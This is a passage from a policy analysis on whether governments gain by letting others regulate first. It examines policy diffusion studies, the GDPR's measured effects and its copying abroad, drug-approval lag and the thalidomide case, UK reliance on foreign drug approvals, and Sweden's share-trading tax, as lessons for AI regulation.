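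Until 2000, location was the best predictor of which other states' policies a state would adopt, but since then it has been party control. On the scale DellaVigna and Kim use to compare influences, the weight of location hardly changed between the 1970s and the 2010s, from 0.36 to 0.42, while the weight of similar voting rose from 0.10 to 0.48. In states where one party held the governorship and both houses of the legislature, the weight of adoption by other states under the same party reached 0.64.

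Growing differences between what voters want in Republican and Democratic states seem to explain little of this change. When DellaVigna and Kim accounted for voters' opinions in surveys and for migration between states, the influence of party control hardly fell. They also found that, between 1990 and 2020, one party gaining full control of a state raised the state's probability of adopting a law associated with that party by about 2 percentage points over the next four years. They found no such effect before 1990.

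The expansion of Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, makes it look doubtful that legislators are learning from results in states run by their own party. The federal government paid the whole cost for newly eligible people until 2016 and 90 percent afterwards. Republican states had more residents who stood to benefit, yet they were slower to join. Among laws that economists had evaluated, DellaVigna and Kim found that party helped to predict the spread of both effective and ineffective ones. They could not observe how well most of the 602 laws worked, so their study is more informative about who follows whom than about how much evidence matters.

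Ideological bias can affect whether officials look at evidence from elsewhere at all. In *Ideology, Learning, and Policy Diffusion* (2015), Butler, Volden and colleagues ran survey experiments in which they told local policymakers across the United States about policies other communities had tried, then asked whether they wanted to learn more. Officials whose ideology inclined them against a policy were less willing to learn about it. They were more willing when the description stressed that the policy had succeeded, or that members of their own party had adopted it elsewhere.

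This may explain why the Brazilian results look more encouraging. Hjort and colleagues found little evidence that officials interpreted research in a way that confirmed what they already believed. But the researchers had chosen the subject and offered those officials the study. A government that waits has to choose for itself which foreign reports to read.

A government that learns from others also has to choose which results to care about. The Center for the Study of Federalism notes that lawmakers may copy a policy because they think it will help them win re-election. Gilardi (2010) found that governments deciding on unemployment benefits learned from both the electoral and the economic results of cuts abroad. Right-wing governments were more likely than left-wing ones to imitate cuts if experience abroad suggested that a government could make them and still be re-elected. Left-wing governments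 were less likely than right-wing ones to imitate cuts that seemed to go with higher unemployment. A minister who watches the EU's AI Act only to see whether it loses anybody votes won't learn whether it protects people.

Governments with strong beliefs can also ignore evidence that contradicts those beliefs. Gilardi and colleagues describe research by Lee and Strang, who found that governments responded to foreign evidence that cutting the public workforce helped the economy and neglected evidence that it did not. Lee and Strang concluded that "when theories and evidence come into conflict, theories win". If AI regulation follows the same pattern, governments that expect rules to stifle innovation will notice the products that companies withhold from Europe and pay less attention to any harm the rules prevent.

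### Where learning has been observed

The clearest evidence of learning comes from policies whose results governments already cared about and could measure, such as health spending and tax payments. Freedom-of-information laws had no comparable measure, and drafters relied on their neighbours' laws. Most AI rules are more like freedom-of-information laws, and a government that follows others may give too much weight to the rules' costs because costs are easier to see than prevented harm.

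Laws also seem to spread more easily between similar places. US states with similar populations and economies have tended to adopt the same laws in recent decades, though the effect is modest. Countries with similar regulatory systems have more similar freedom-of-information laws. Berliner points out that this could mean either that drafters looked for models suited to their own institutions or that each country worked alone and similar institutions led to similar laws.

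Officials may not check whether a foreign result applies to them. The Brazilian officials would pay more to see a large study than a small one, but no more for one from a country with an income closer to Brazil's. How far a result holds elsewhere is hard to judge, and early adopters may differ from followers in ways that matter. Gilardi and colleagues found that the first countries to reform hospital payments tended to be those where few political actors could block a law, although this finding was less robust than their others. A country with many such actors would have learned mostly from places where reform was easier to pass.

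Finally, someone has to find the evidence and work out what it means at home. The Brazilian mayors had a presenter to explain the research and a printed summary to take away. Hospital payment reform required much more work. *Cross-national policy learning in health system reform* (Schmid and Götze, 2009) examines three late adopters of the payment system: Germany, Switzerland and the Netherlands. Each had to carry out intensive studies, work with the groups affected and adapt the system to its own needs. Germany started from Australia's version, and Switzerland later started from Germany's. Foreign experience helped but was not enough, because reform also depended on new rules for competition between health insurers.

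Poorer governments may lack the money to study other countries' laws closely. In 2000 a committee of Nigeria's House of Representatives decided to visit countries with freedom-of-information laws to see how the laws worked. A shortage of money limited the tour. The members went to the United States and Britain, where they met campaigners for such laws, among others. Nigeria passed its own law in 2011.

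## What did other countries learn from Europe's data protection law?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on how organisations may use information about people. The EU passed it in April 2016 and gave organisations until 25 May 2018 to comply. It covers any data that relates to a person, including the identifiers websites use to recognise a returning visitor. An organisation needs one of six legal grounds to use such data, such as the person's consent or a contract with them. People can ask an organisation to show them their data, correct it or delete it. Organisations have 72 hours to report a data breach. Each member state has an authority that enforces the law, and fines can reach €20 million or 4 percent of a company's worldwide annual revenue, whichever is greater.

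Many countries have since written similar laws, and economists have spent years measuring the effects of Europe's. We can therefore compare when useful evidence appeared with when those countries acted.

### What economists measured

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between July 2016 and October 2019. The store offered 2.8 million apps in late 2017 and almost a million fewer by the end of 2018. The study concluded that the GDPR had driven out about a third of the available apps and that the number of new apps then fell by 47 percent.

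The apps that were never launched probably matter more than the ones that were withdrawn. Developers know how many people use an existing app, so they would mostly have withdrawn those that hardly anyone wanted. They are much worse at predicting which new apps will succeed. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations within a year fell almost as much as the total number of new apps, which suggests that the law kept out future successes along with failures. Janßen and colleagues estimated that consumers would eventually lose about a third of the benefit they get from apps.

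Kollnig and Binns (2022) replied in *The Cost of the GDPR for Apps* that Google itself had removed many of the missing apps. Google was clearing out old and low-quality apps on a larger scale than ever before, and more than 100,000 apps disappeared on a single day, over a month before the GDPR applied. Apple's store, which had always removed outdated apps, lost only about a tenth of its apps in the quarters after the law took effect, and it had been shrinking at a similar rate before.

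This is a good objection to the figure for apps that left, but a weaker one to the figure for new apps. Janßen and colleagues found that the number of new apps in Apple's store had also fallen by half by late 2018, which Google's clean-up can't explain. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one. The survey supports the claim that the law reduced the number of apps, but it doesn't show by how much. A worldwide slowdown in app development could also have reduced the number of new apps in both stores.

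Johnson (2022) reviewed the wider literature in *Economic Research on Privacy Regulation* and found that most studies reported harm to firms. One study compared investment in young technology companies in the EU and the United States, and attributed a 26 percent fall in the number of EU deals to the GDPR. Others found that the GDPR made the market for website technology more concentrated, because websites that cut back on outside suppliers tended to keep the larger ones.

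Privacy also improved in some ways. EU firms stored less data on Microsoft's cloud service and did less computing there. Websites sent visitor data to fewer outside companies, but the number returned to its earlier level within a few months. *Before and after GDPR* (Kollnig, Binns and colleagues, 2021) compared nearly two million Android apps from before and after the law and found little change in tracking by outside companies. Janßen and colleagues did find that apps became less intrusive, judging partly by how often they asked for access to things like location or contacts, but part of that decline had begun before the GDPR.

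### Why the evidence is disputed

To measure a law's effect, economists usually compare the firms it covers with similar firms it does not cover. The GDPR leaves few unaffected firms for this comparison. A Canadian online shop that delivers to the EU has to comply, and some international companies changed their practices for customers everywhere. The law also took effect across the EU on the same day, so researchers can't compare member states that started early with those that started late. Even in the study of investment, the comparison is imperfect, because investors can move money between Europe and the United States.

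Compliance was uneven as well. In one survey, most firms admitted they were not ready when the deadline arrived. The European Commission acknowledged in 2019 that weak enforcement had kept the law from reaching its potential. Regulators repeatedly criticised online advertising companies for collecting data before they had consent, but according to Johnson they didn't fine that industry until the end of 2020. When a study from those years finds a small effect on privacy, the law may be badly designed, or firms may have ignored it. Only the second explanation would give a follower reason to adopt the same text and hire more inspectors.

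The GDPR also changes some of the data used to measure its effects. Adobe's service for counting website visits and sales recorded about 12 percent less activity from EU users after May 2018. Some of the missing users were still visiting but had refused to let Adobe record them, so the real fall may have been as small as 0.5 percent. Data breaches present the opposite problem, because a duty to report them should make breaches rarer but reports of them more common.

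To estimate what privacy is worth, researchers asked Polish university students, before the GDPR applied, how much they would pay for four of the rights it gives them. The answers added up to €6.50 a month, or €78 a year. Basing a national policy on the stated preferences of some students would be risky. In another survey, repeated each year from 2018 to 2020, Norwegian students reported no increase in their sense of control over their data.

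Johnson acknowledges that economists have documented the GDPR's unintended consequences but may have neglected its intended ones. An official who read the literature in 2022 would have found many drawbacks and only scattered evidence of benefits, but that would have been a poor reason to conclude that the benefits were small.

### How long would a follower have had to wait?

Janßen and colleagues published their estimate in May 2022, six years after the EU passed the GDPR. For the first two of those years, a transition period, companies did not have to comply. The researchers then observed apps under the law for about 17 months and published the results two and a half years later.

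Some evidence came sooner, as the table shows.

| By | Time since the GDPR applied | What a follower could have read |
|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | Not yet applied | The law's text and forecasts of compliance costs |
| End of 2019 | 1½ years | The European Commission's report on weak enforcement |
| End of 2021 | 3½ years | Studies of web traffic and investment; Kollnig and colleagues on tracking in apps |
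| End of 2022 | 4½ years | Janßen and colleagues on new and withdrawn apps; Johnson's review |

A government that gave itself two years to learn from the GDPR, starting the day the EU passed it, would have had to decide before the law applied to anyone. If the two years had started in May 2018, when the law took effect, the government would have learned that the authorities were slow to enforce it, but little about whether it was worth having.

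Such a lag can change the result of the worked example, where waiting two years for foreign evidence was worth 48 units and adopting a permanent rule at once was worth 28. Each further year reduces the value of waiting by 6 units, so waiting loses its advantage when the total wait reaches five years and four months. At six years, it is worth only 24. Immediately adopting a rule that parliament could repeal after six years if the evidence was bad would be worth about 41. These figures assume that the evidence is conclusive, which the evidence on the GDPR was not.

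A government can shorten the lag by starting its waiting period when a foreign law takes effect and by paying for its own analysis. It can do little to shorten the time firms need to adjust.

### Did the followers imitate?

When the GDPR took effect, the EU's justice commissioner, Věra Jourová, said the EU wanted "to set the global standard" for privacy, according to *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026), a report by ITIF, a think tank critical of EU regulation. Johnson counted more than a dozen countries, including Brazil and China, that passed privacy laws between the GDPR and late 2022. Most of them legislated before economists had published the main estimates of the GDPR's economic effects, so they can't have waited for that evidence.

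In the slide presentation *The Political Economy of Data Protection Laws*, McNicholas and Crum (2024) conclude that many governments imitated rather than learned. They compare the wording of data protection laws from around the world. On one of their scales, two identical laws score 0 and two laws with no wording in common score 1. India's 1956 Companies Act scores 0.54 against the British act it copied, while two unrelated tax provisions from the United States and Germany score 0.93. The average pair of data protection laws scores 0.75, about the same as the first American copyright law and the British law that inspired it, so the typical pair looks related but not copied.

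McNicholas and Crum infer, mainly from timing, that data protection legislators were copying one another before anyone could know the results. The most similar pairs of data protection laws were on average 3.5 years apart, compared with about 8.5 years for gaming compacts, the agreements between US states and Native American tribes about casinos.

There are several problems with this inference:

- The averages cover only the four most similar pairs of each kind. McNicholas and Crum use a set of 148 data protection laws elsewhere in the presentation, and 148 laws form more than 10,000 pairs.
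- Two similar laws may both follow the EU. If one country adopts a version of the GDPR in 2019 and another does so in 2022, their laws are three years apart, but the second country waited six years after the EU acted.
- Many countries legislated in the same period, so even two data protection laws chosen at random might be only a few years apart. A fairer test would compare the 3.5 years with the average gap between all such laws.

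They also report that the adoption of data protection laws rarely paused. Periods of "stasis" made up 13.5 percent of the time, compared with about three-quarters for gaming compacts. But with so many countries involved, at least one is likely to pass a law in almost any year, even if each waited a long time before acting.

It is also unclear whether close copying is unusually common in data protection law. On the scale described above, 14 percent of pairs of data protection laws count as similar, against 13 percent of pairs of gaming compacts. On the other scale McNicholas and Crum use, the figures are 1.4 percent for data protection laws and 7.4 percent for compacts.

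A legislature that acted three and a half years after the GDPR began to apply could not have read the 2022 estimate for apps, but we can't tell from the date what did persuade it. It may have relied on older evidence, because European data protection law predates the GDPR. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* traces other countries' attraction to the European model back to a Council of Europe convention of 1981 and an EU directive of 1995. By 2018 a country following Europe had more than twenty years of experience with the directive to study. That experience was of limited use, though, because authorities had enforced the older rules so weakly that many firms could safely ignore them.

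Legislators may also have wanted to make it easier for companies to transfer personal data from the EU to their country. Transfers are easier if the European Commission has judged a country's data protection adequate. By 2022, 14 countries had this status, including Japan, New Zealand and Uruguay. A government that wants it has good reason to follow the European text closely, whether or not the GDPR has improved anyone's privacy. Evidence about the law's effects is unlikely to change that government's decision, so waiting for it would only delay the benefit.

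### What case studies add

Researchers who have looked at individual countries find more thought behind these laws than the similarity of the texts suggests. In *The diffusion of data privacy laws in Southeast Asia* (2024), the political scientist Corning argues that governments in the region used the GDPR as a template but had their own reasons to legislate. As more of daily life moved online, threats to data security increased and people began to demand protection. Governments learned from these domestic problems that they needed a law, but not whether the European one works.

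In *The EU's Digital Footprint*, Zhang (2025) traced how 28 kinds of European provision entered the law of Japan and Singapore. Japan had adopted three by 2005, and added twelve by 2016 and two more by 2022. Most of the change came before the GDPR applied, and Zhang attributes it to earlier European rules and decades of contact. In 1980, Japan had helped draft privacy guidelines at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. Masao Horibe, a member of the expert group that wrote them, later helped draft Japan's law and chaired the commission that enforces it.

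Zhang finds signs that Japan learned from Europe early on, when officials referred to European rules while drafting its 2003 data protection law. For the later reforms, Zhang gives more weight to *socialisation*, in which officials absorb another government's standards through repeated contact. But Zhang counts references to foreign models and government-funded comparisons as evidence of learning, so officials can meet this standard without knowing anything about a law's effects.

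Singapore moved more slowly and for commercial reasons. It began with voluntary codes for business. In 2002 an official committee noted that the 1999 code had ignored European limits on sending data abroad, and worried that Singaporean companies would be at a disadvantage. Hong Kong, a rival trading centre, already had a privacy law. Singapore responded with a better voluntary code and passed a binding law only in 2012. Zhang says the main motive was competition. Yet Singapore's working papers also compared several countries' laws, which could equally count as learning.

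### A close copy and an adaptation

Zambia's law is one of the closer copies of the GDPR that McNicholas and Crum describe. It lists the same six grounds for using personal data and requires organisations to assess privacy risks in the same three situations: automated decisions with legal effect, large-scale use of sensitive data and systematic monitoring of public areas.

Singapore adopted nine of Zhang's 28 provisions in three steps between 2002 and 2022. Its 2012 law included a right to withdraw consent and created a new supervisory authority. A later revision added a duty to report data breaches within three days, much like the GDPR's. By Zhang's count, Singapore still had no equivalent of the GDPR's risk assessments in 2022. Its government presented the law as a way to make the country a trusted place for business as well as to protect individuals. China adopted much of the GDPR's consumer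 protection but, as Zhang reports, rejected the principle that privacy is a fundamental right.

Neither study measures whether people in Zambia or Singapore have more privacy as a result, so they don't show that adapting a law works better than copying it. A close copy saves drafting time, and foreign companies already understand it, but the country still needs staff to enforce it. Even within the EU, where the text is the same everywhere, Johnson reports that the GDPR had larger effects in countries where firms considered the regulator strict. A country that copies the law without hiring enforcers may get an effect closer to the weakest in Europe.

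Ten years of voluntary codes also let Singapore's officials watch how domestic companies handled data before making any duty binding. They could not have learned this by copying a foreign law. However, Singaporeans went ten years longer without legal protection.

### What the EU now wants to change

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws, including the GDPR and, in a separate proposal, the AI Act. The most contested change to the GDPR concerned the definition of personal data. Suppose a hospital replaces patients' names with codes, keeps the key and gives the records to a research company. Under this change, the records might no longer count as personal data for the company if it had no realistic way to identify the patients, even though the hospital could.

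The Commission also wanted fewer pop-up banners asking visitors to accept cookies, the small files that websites use to recognise them. According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*, people would be able to answer with one click and save their preferences in their browser.

In February 2026 the EU's data protection authorities supported some of the simplifications but objected to the new definition. By May, a draft from the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, had deleted three of the Commission's four main GDPR reforms, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026).

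The Council settled its position on 21 October 2026. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the Council kept the existing definition of personal data. Its position would let organisations use some sensitive data to train AI models, with safeguards, and let websites place certain cookies without asking, such as those that measure their audience. The final negotiations can't start until the European Parliament has a position too. In *Ranking*, the campaign group noyb counted more than 1,000 amendments proposed in Parliament to the privacy parts of the package.

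Other countries should treat these proposals as better evidence of what companies and governments find burdensome about the GDPR than of how well it protects people. *Digitaler Omnibus* (Turki, 2026), a report on the German news site netzpolitik.org, says the Commission made them without first fully assessing their likely effects. Ministers have defended the package mainly as a way to cut compliance costs and make Europe more competitive. The plan for fewer cookie banners is probably the most useful part for countries drafting their own laws, because the Commission and the Council both want it and a new law can avoid the problem from the start.

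The dispute also shows how hard a large data protection law can be to amend. More than ten years after the EU passed the GDPR, its institutions still had not agreed on this revision, partly because the European Parliament and most of the 27 member governments have to approve it. Japan amended its 2003 law substantially in 2015 and again in 2020. A country with a single national parliament may be able to correct a similar law sooner, and would then have less to gain from waiting for Europe to correct its own.

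## What does drug approval show about letting others go first?

In September 1960 the American company Merrell applied to sell thalidomide in the United States. Doctors in Europe were already prescribing it as a sedative and to pregnant women for morning sickness. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US medicines regulator, had 60 days to reject the application. If it did nothing, the drug would be approved automatically, as WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026) explains. The file went to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had joined the agency a month earlier.

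Kelsey thought the drug sounded too good, and Merrell had offered testimonials instead of the clinical data she wanted. She rejected the application four times. According to UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe*, in February 1961 she came across a letter in the *British Medical Journal* from a doctor whose patients had developed nerve damage in their hands and feet. The letter prompted her to ask Merrell for proof that thalidomide did not harm a fetus. Merrell replied that a warning label would be enough.

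By then doctors in Europe and Australia were seeing a rise in birth defects, which they traced to thalidomide. The German manufacturer told Merrell on 29 November 1961 that it was taking the drug off the market (Scientific American, *Where Did All the Thalidomide Pills Distributed in the U.S. Go?*). Merrell gave up its US application four months later.

Worldwide, about 8,000 children were born with missing or malformed limbs, and another 5,000 to 7,000 may have died before birth. Discover's *The Heroine of the FDA* gives a higher figure of over 10,000 affected children in 46 countries. The United States had 17 cases. Ten of them came from pills that Merrell had sent to 1,267 doctors for what it called a trial, and Kelsey's rejections did not stop that trial.

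Kelsey held up the application because the company had not shown that its drug was safe, not because she was waiting to learn from other countries. Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?* notes that in the autumn of 1960 she had no idea what was happening in Europe. The delay happened to last long enough for other countries to discover that the drug was unsafe, and she could use their evidence because she read foreign journals and had the legal power to reject the application.

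People remember thalidomide because it turned out so badly. A year's delay to a harmless drug attracts little attention, so one famous case can't show whether letting other countries go first is usually safer.

### Are drugs safer after a few years abroad?

Companies test a new drug on several thousand people at most before they apply to sell it. A trial of that size will normally miss a reaction that affects fewer than one patient in a thousand, and it may also miss dangerous combinations with other medicines. Regulators learn about these problems once many people take the drug. If those people live in another country, a regulator that waited to approve the drug gets this information without exposing its own patients.

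Grabowski and Wang (2008), in *Do faster food and drug administration drug reviews adversely affect patient safety?*, looked for this benefit in 293 drugs that the FDA approved between 1992 and 2002. For each drug, they counted the serious reactions, including deaths, hospital stays and lasting disability, that health professionals reported in the year of its US launch and the next two years. They compared these counts with the drug's *launch lag*, the number of months it had been on sale elsewhere before it reached the United States. They adjusted for how much Americans used the drug, which diseases it treated, how novel it was, and the patients' age and sex.

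The average drug had 60 reports of serious reactions a year. A drug that reached the United States 12 months after its first launch abroad had about 20 fewer a year than one launched first in the United States. By contrast, Grabowski and Wang found no clear link between serious reactions and the time the FDA spent on its review. A year of use by foreign patients apparently revealed more than extra months of FDA review.

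Olson (2013), in *Eliminating the U.S. drug lag*, studied drugs approved from 1990 to 2004 and also found fewer serious reactions among those with a longer history on foreign markets. But drugs launched first in the United States, which had no foreign history, had fewer serious reactions than drugs launched first abroad, which seems to contradict the first finding.

Both can be true because Olson estimated the two effects together. A drug that launched in Germany three years before reaching the United States would do better than one that launched there only two months before, since doctors had time to discover its problems. A drug that launched first in the United States would also do better than the two-month one, although neither has much of a record. Olson suggests that a US launch signals something about the quality of the application that outsiders cannot see. Presumably, a company with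 strong data is more willing to start with a demanding regulator.

When she analysed novel and less novel drugs separately, the advantage of a US launch was almost the same size in both groups. This is evidence against another explanation she considered, that companies might have been using the US market to launch near-copies of existing drugs, whose risks doctors already understood.

Her result also helps explain why Grabowski and Wang's earlier study found no significant difference between drugs launched abroad first and all the others when it ignored how many months earlier the foreign launch came. If drugs that start abroad are a little worse to begin with but arrive with more information, the two effects will partly cancel out.

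Selection affects these studies in another way, because they include only drugs that the FDA approved. They would omit thalidomide and any other drug that failed abroad before it could reach American pharmacies, so they leave out what may be the largest benefit of a long lag. On the other hand, a drug that arrives after five years abroad has lasted that long on the market, and its maker may have brought it over because it was doing well. American patients still benefit from that, but the benefit comes from the company's choice of drug rather than from anything American doctors or officials learned.

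The counts are also imperfect because doctors report reactions voluntarily. The FDA particularly encourages them to report unexpected reactions, so they may not report a side effect that colleagues in Europe described years ago. Part of the drop could therefore reflect less reporting rather than fewer reactions. Still, the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than the figure of 20. Two studies with overlapping data found fewer serious reports for drugs that had spent longer on the market abroad, and there is an obvious reason to expect this.

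### What patients lose

In October 1962, largely because of thalidomide, Congress required companies to get the FDA's approval before selling a drug and to prove that it worked. Americans then began to get many new medicines later than Europeans did, which critics called the "drug lag".

William Wardell, who directed a centre for the study of drug development at the University of Rochester, was one of the most persistent critics of American drug regulation. His *Rx More Regulation or Better Therapies?* compared the United States with Britain from 1962 to early 1979. In the nine areas of medicine he examined, three to four times as many new drugs were available only in Britain as were available only in the United States. Of the drugs that reached both countries, about twice as many came to Britain first. The United States was the 41st country to approve lithium for mania and the 51st to approve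 rifampin for tuberculosis.

The FDA answered that going without new drugs had spared Americans their side effects, citing the heart drug practolol. Wardell accepted that practolol was toxic but estimated that, used as well as possible in heart attack patients, it would save at least 10,000 American lives a year. Practolol could therefore be evidence for or against waiting, depending on whether one counted the patients it harmed or those who died without it.

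*Peltzman Revisited* (Mulligan 2021) summarises the economist Sam Peltzman's 1973 study of a 1962 US law that required stronger proof that drugs work. Peltzman estimated that the law cut the number of new drugs from 41 a year to 16. The missing drugs were apparently not just the useless ones, because ineffective drugs made up a slightly larger share of sales after the law than before. He concluded that the law cost consumers about as much as a tax of 5 to 10 percent on their prescriptions. But he was measuring the effect of a stricter standard of proof, and much of the cost came from drugs that never appeared at all, so his estimate doesn't show what the US would have lost by approving the same drugs a year or two after Britain.

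The gap persisted into the 1980s, when new drugs reached the United States 27.7 months later than Britain, according to research cited in *PDUFA and Initial U.S. Drug Launches* (Olson, 2009). In 1992 Congress required companies to pay fees so that the FDA could hire more reviewers, and in return the agency accepted deadlines. From 1982 to 1992, 44 new drugs were launched first in the United States, and in the following eleven years 156 were. Americans got medicines sooner, but the FDA had much less foreign experience to learn from.

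More recently, Cardona, Sánchez and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Clinical and economic impact of the availability of innovative therapies* that timely approval of treatments for advanced lung cancer would have avoided 8,694 deaths in Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Mexico between 2006 and 2021. For each country, they estimated how death rates among men changed as more treatments won approval, adjusting for how many men developed the disease. They then calculated how far each country had fallen behind the FDA, allowing its regulator a year for its own review.

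That figure is probably a rough guide. The number of approved treatments rose throughout the period, so the figure could include the effects of anything else that steadily improved, such as diagnosis. Approval also doesn't mean that a hospital can afford the drug. Roche, which sells cancer medicines and would benefit from faster approval, took part in the research.

Companies cause part of the delay by applying later in some countries than in others. *Review Times For New Drugs And Submission Delays*, a study of 241 drugs that the United States or the EU approved between 2014 and 2018, measured regulators' review times separately from companies' delays in applying. It found that the typical review time ranged from 9.2 months in Japan to 14.1 months in the EU, while the typical delay before a company applied ranged from nothing in the United States to 18.5 months in Australia. Companies applied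 about six months sooner, on average, for drugs with moderate or high medical value than for drugs that added little.

Companies sometimes never seek approval in a country that lets others go first. *Transition from drug lag to drug loss in pediatric oncology* found that, among the American children's cancer drugs Japan approved, the typical lag fell from 48.9 months to 21.1 months for the more recent drugs. But Japan had not approved many of the American drugs at all, and few of those still unapproved after about two years were approved later.

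Whether a year's wait is worthwhile therefore depends heavily on the drug. If it is barely better than existing treatments, patients lose little by waiting, and the country can learn from other countries' experience whether the drug is safe. If it prevents deaths that nothing else prevents, waiting is worthwhile only if it reveals a very serious danger. Mulligan estimates the loss in an extreme case, a six-month delay to the COVID-19 vaccines in the United States. He assumes that 250,000 people would die in six months without a vaccine, that a vaccine would prevent 90 percent of those deaths, and that each life is worth $2.1 million, a low value chosen because most victims were old or ill. The loss comes to about $470 billion, not counting the effects of closed schools and businesses.

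Regulators may not weigh these losses evenly. Grabowski and Wang describe the argument that an official who approves a dangerous drug is publicly embarrassed, while the patients who die waiting for a good one are hard to identify. If that is right, a regulator left to itself will tend to wait too long.

### Using another regulator's work

A regulator can also take advantage of being second without waiting for years. *Reliance* means using another regulator's assessment in one's own decision while keeping the final say. Britain introduced a broad version, the International Recognition Procedure, on 1 January 2024. Its regulator is the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). Under the September 2025 guidance, MHRA's *International Recognition Procedure*, an application for a new medicine goes through these steps:

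1. The company wins approval from a regulator on Britain's list, which covers Australia, Canada, Japan, Singapore, Switzerland, the United States, and the EU with its close neighbours. That regulator must have carried out a full review of its own. If it relied on somebody else's, the approval does not count.
2. The company fills in a form that determines how closely the MHRA will look. A straightforward medicine that won approval in the past two years can take a 60-day route. A 110-day route applies if, for example, the drug is the first of its kind, the foreign approval was conditional, or the main trials had no comparison group.
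3. The company hands over the foreign regulator's assessment reports, complete and in English. It lists every difference between the two applications and discloses whether any other regulator on the list has refused or withdrawn the product.
4. The MHRA makes a targeted assessment instead of repeating the whole review. It can reject the medicine if it finds the evidence too weak. If major objections remain on the longer route, it takes expert advice and moves the application to the normal 210-day timetable.
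5. After approval, the company must tell the MHRA without delay if the foreign regulator decides that the drug's benefits no longer outweigh its risks.

The ban on relying on an approval that itself relied on another regulator's review is important. Without it, Britain could rely on a Singaporean approval that relied on a Swiss one. Three approvals might then rest on one set of reviewers, and their mistake would look like a consensus.

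*A Review of the UK's International Recognition Procedure*, by Wang, Zhang and Uddin, gives figures for the first 16 months. The MHRA had decided 456 applications, including 25 for new active substances (the ingredients that produce a medicine's effect). On the longer route, new substances took 184 days on average, slightly more than the 170 allowed (110 days plus up to 60 for the company to answer questions). Eleven of the 14 substances on that route came with an EU assessment. The other three came with American or Canadian assessments and reached Britain before the EU had approved them.

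Jallow, O'Neill and colleagues compared four regulators over a longer period in *The Impact of Brexit on Pharmaceutical Regulation and Approval in the UK*, a study for a 2026 conference.

| Regulator | New active substances approved, 2021–2024 | Approval lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 219 | 1.6 |
| EU | 127 | 5.3 |
| Switzerland | 124 | 11.4 |
| United Kingdom | 99 | 7.9 |

Sixty-three percent of the British approvals relied on EU decisions, and another 10 percent relied on decisions elsewhere. Using data from 2016 onwards, Jallow and colleagues also estimated that British approvals took 114 percent longer than the EU's after Brexit. They conclude that leaving the EU's system has not made British drug approval faster or more independent, but that relying on other regulators' decisions has largely preserved Britain's access to new medicines.

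The low British total can't fairly be blamed on reliance. The new procedure existed for only the last of the four years, although an earlier one already let Britain rely on EU decisions. Companies may also apply later in Britain because its market is smaller than the EU's, as they do in Australia. Judging the effect of reliance would require a comparison with a Britain that reviewed every drug from scratch, which nobody can observe.

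On average, Britain approves drugs less than three months after the EU, which is too soon for European patients to reveal much about a rare side effect. British officials mostly borrow the EU's reading of the clinical trials, which saves them work. They get the results of wider use only after British patients have started taking the drug too. The arrangement still makes sense because a regulator can withdraw a medicine. Britain is like the parliament in the worked example that adopts a rule at once and repeals it if the evidence is bad, except that much of Britain's evidence comes from abroad.

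### Why medicines suit a follower

Drug regulators should be able to learn more from going second than regulators in almost any other field. A tablet contains the same molecule in Berlin and Boston, and the British procedure requires the same ingredients in the same amounts. Human bodies are also much more alike than legal systems, so a foreign result is likely to hold at home.

Doctors also have a system for reporting harm, and regulators act on the reports quickly. For medicines that the EU approved between 2001 and 2010, the French and British regulators typically issued safety warnings about the same drug 12 days apart, according to *Inconsistencies among European Union Pharmaceutical Regulator Safety Communications*. In the thalidomide case, most Americans first heard of the harm from a newspaper report in July 1962, almost eight months after the drug was withdrawn in Germany. A medicines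 regulator also knows which foreign regulators it trusts and can read the full reasoning behind their decisions.

Some decisions about AI look fairly similar to drug approval. A health regulator might have to judge an X-ray-reading program that hospitals abroad have used for two years. A tax authority might consider buying a fraud-detection system that another country's tax authority already uses. Even a regulator deciding whether to allow a particular frontier model may be judging a product that people elsewhere already use. In each case the follower can ask what the product did. But somebody abroad must have recorded the failures, and the follower needs to know that it is getting the same version, since a developer can change software far more easily than a drug company can change a molecule.

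A parliament deciding whether to require licences, audits or incident reports for AI has a different problem, because it needs to learn about a rule rather than a product. Medicine has learned about its rules much more slowly than about its products. About 14 months after Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, other countries' experience had settled whether the drug was safe. Economists were still disputing in 2021 whether the 1962 law that followed had done more good than harm.

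## What does financial regulation show about letting others go first?

Financial firms can respond to a new rule quickly. A broker may send an order to London instead of Stockholm on the day a Swedish tax takes effect, and both exchanges will record the change. A regulator that waits should therefore be able to learn the effects of a financial rule sooner than economists learned the effects of the 1962 drug law.

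### Sweden taxes share trading

Sweden began taxing share trades on 1 January 1984. The buyer and the seller each paid 0.5 percent of the price, which doubled to 1 percent each in July 1986. According to Barr and Sellin's *Throwing sand in the gears*, a paper from Sweden's central bank, the government introduced the tax because it needed revenue and because trade unions resented high pay in a sector they considered unproductive. The government put less emphasis on its hope that the tax would discourage short-term speculation and make prices steadier.

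Umlauf (1993), in *Transaction Taxes and the Behavior of the Swedish Stock-Market*, studied the years from 1980 to 1987 and found that share prices and turnover fell after Sweden introduced its transaction tax, but volatility did not. When the rate reached 2 percent, much of the trading moved to London.

Foreign investors could usually avoid the tax by trading Swedish shares abroad through a foreign broker, because the law taxed the services of Swedish brokers. Campbell and Froot (1994), in *International Experiences with Securities Transaction Taxes*, report that a group of large American investors paid 68 percent of the full tax in 1987 but only 13 percent in 1990. Swedish investors found the tax harder to avoid, partly because Sweden also taxed money they moved offshore, and they tended to trade less instead.

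The table shows how much of the trading in large Swedish companies took place in Stockholm rather than London or New York, according to Campbell and Froot.

| | 1988 | 1989 | 1990 | 1991 | 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax on a trade, both sides together | 2% | 2% | 2% | 1% | None |
| Stockholm's share, all shares | 61% | 57% | 56% | 52% | 56% |
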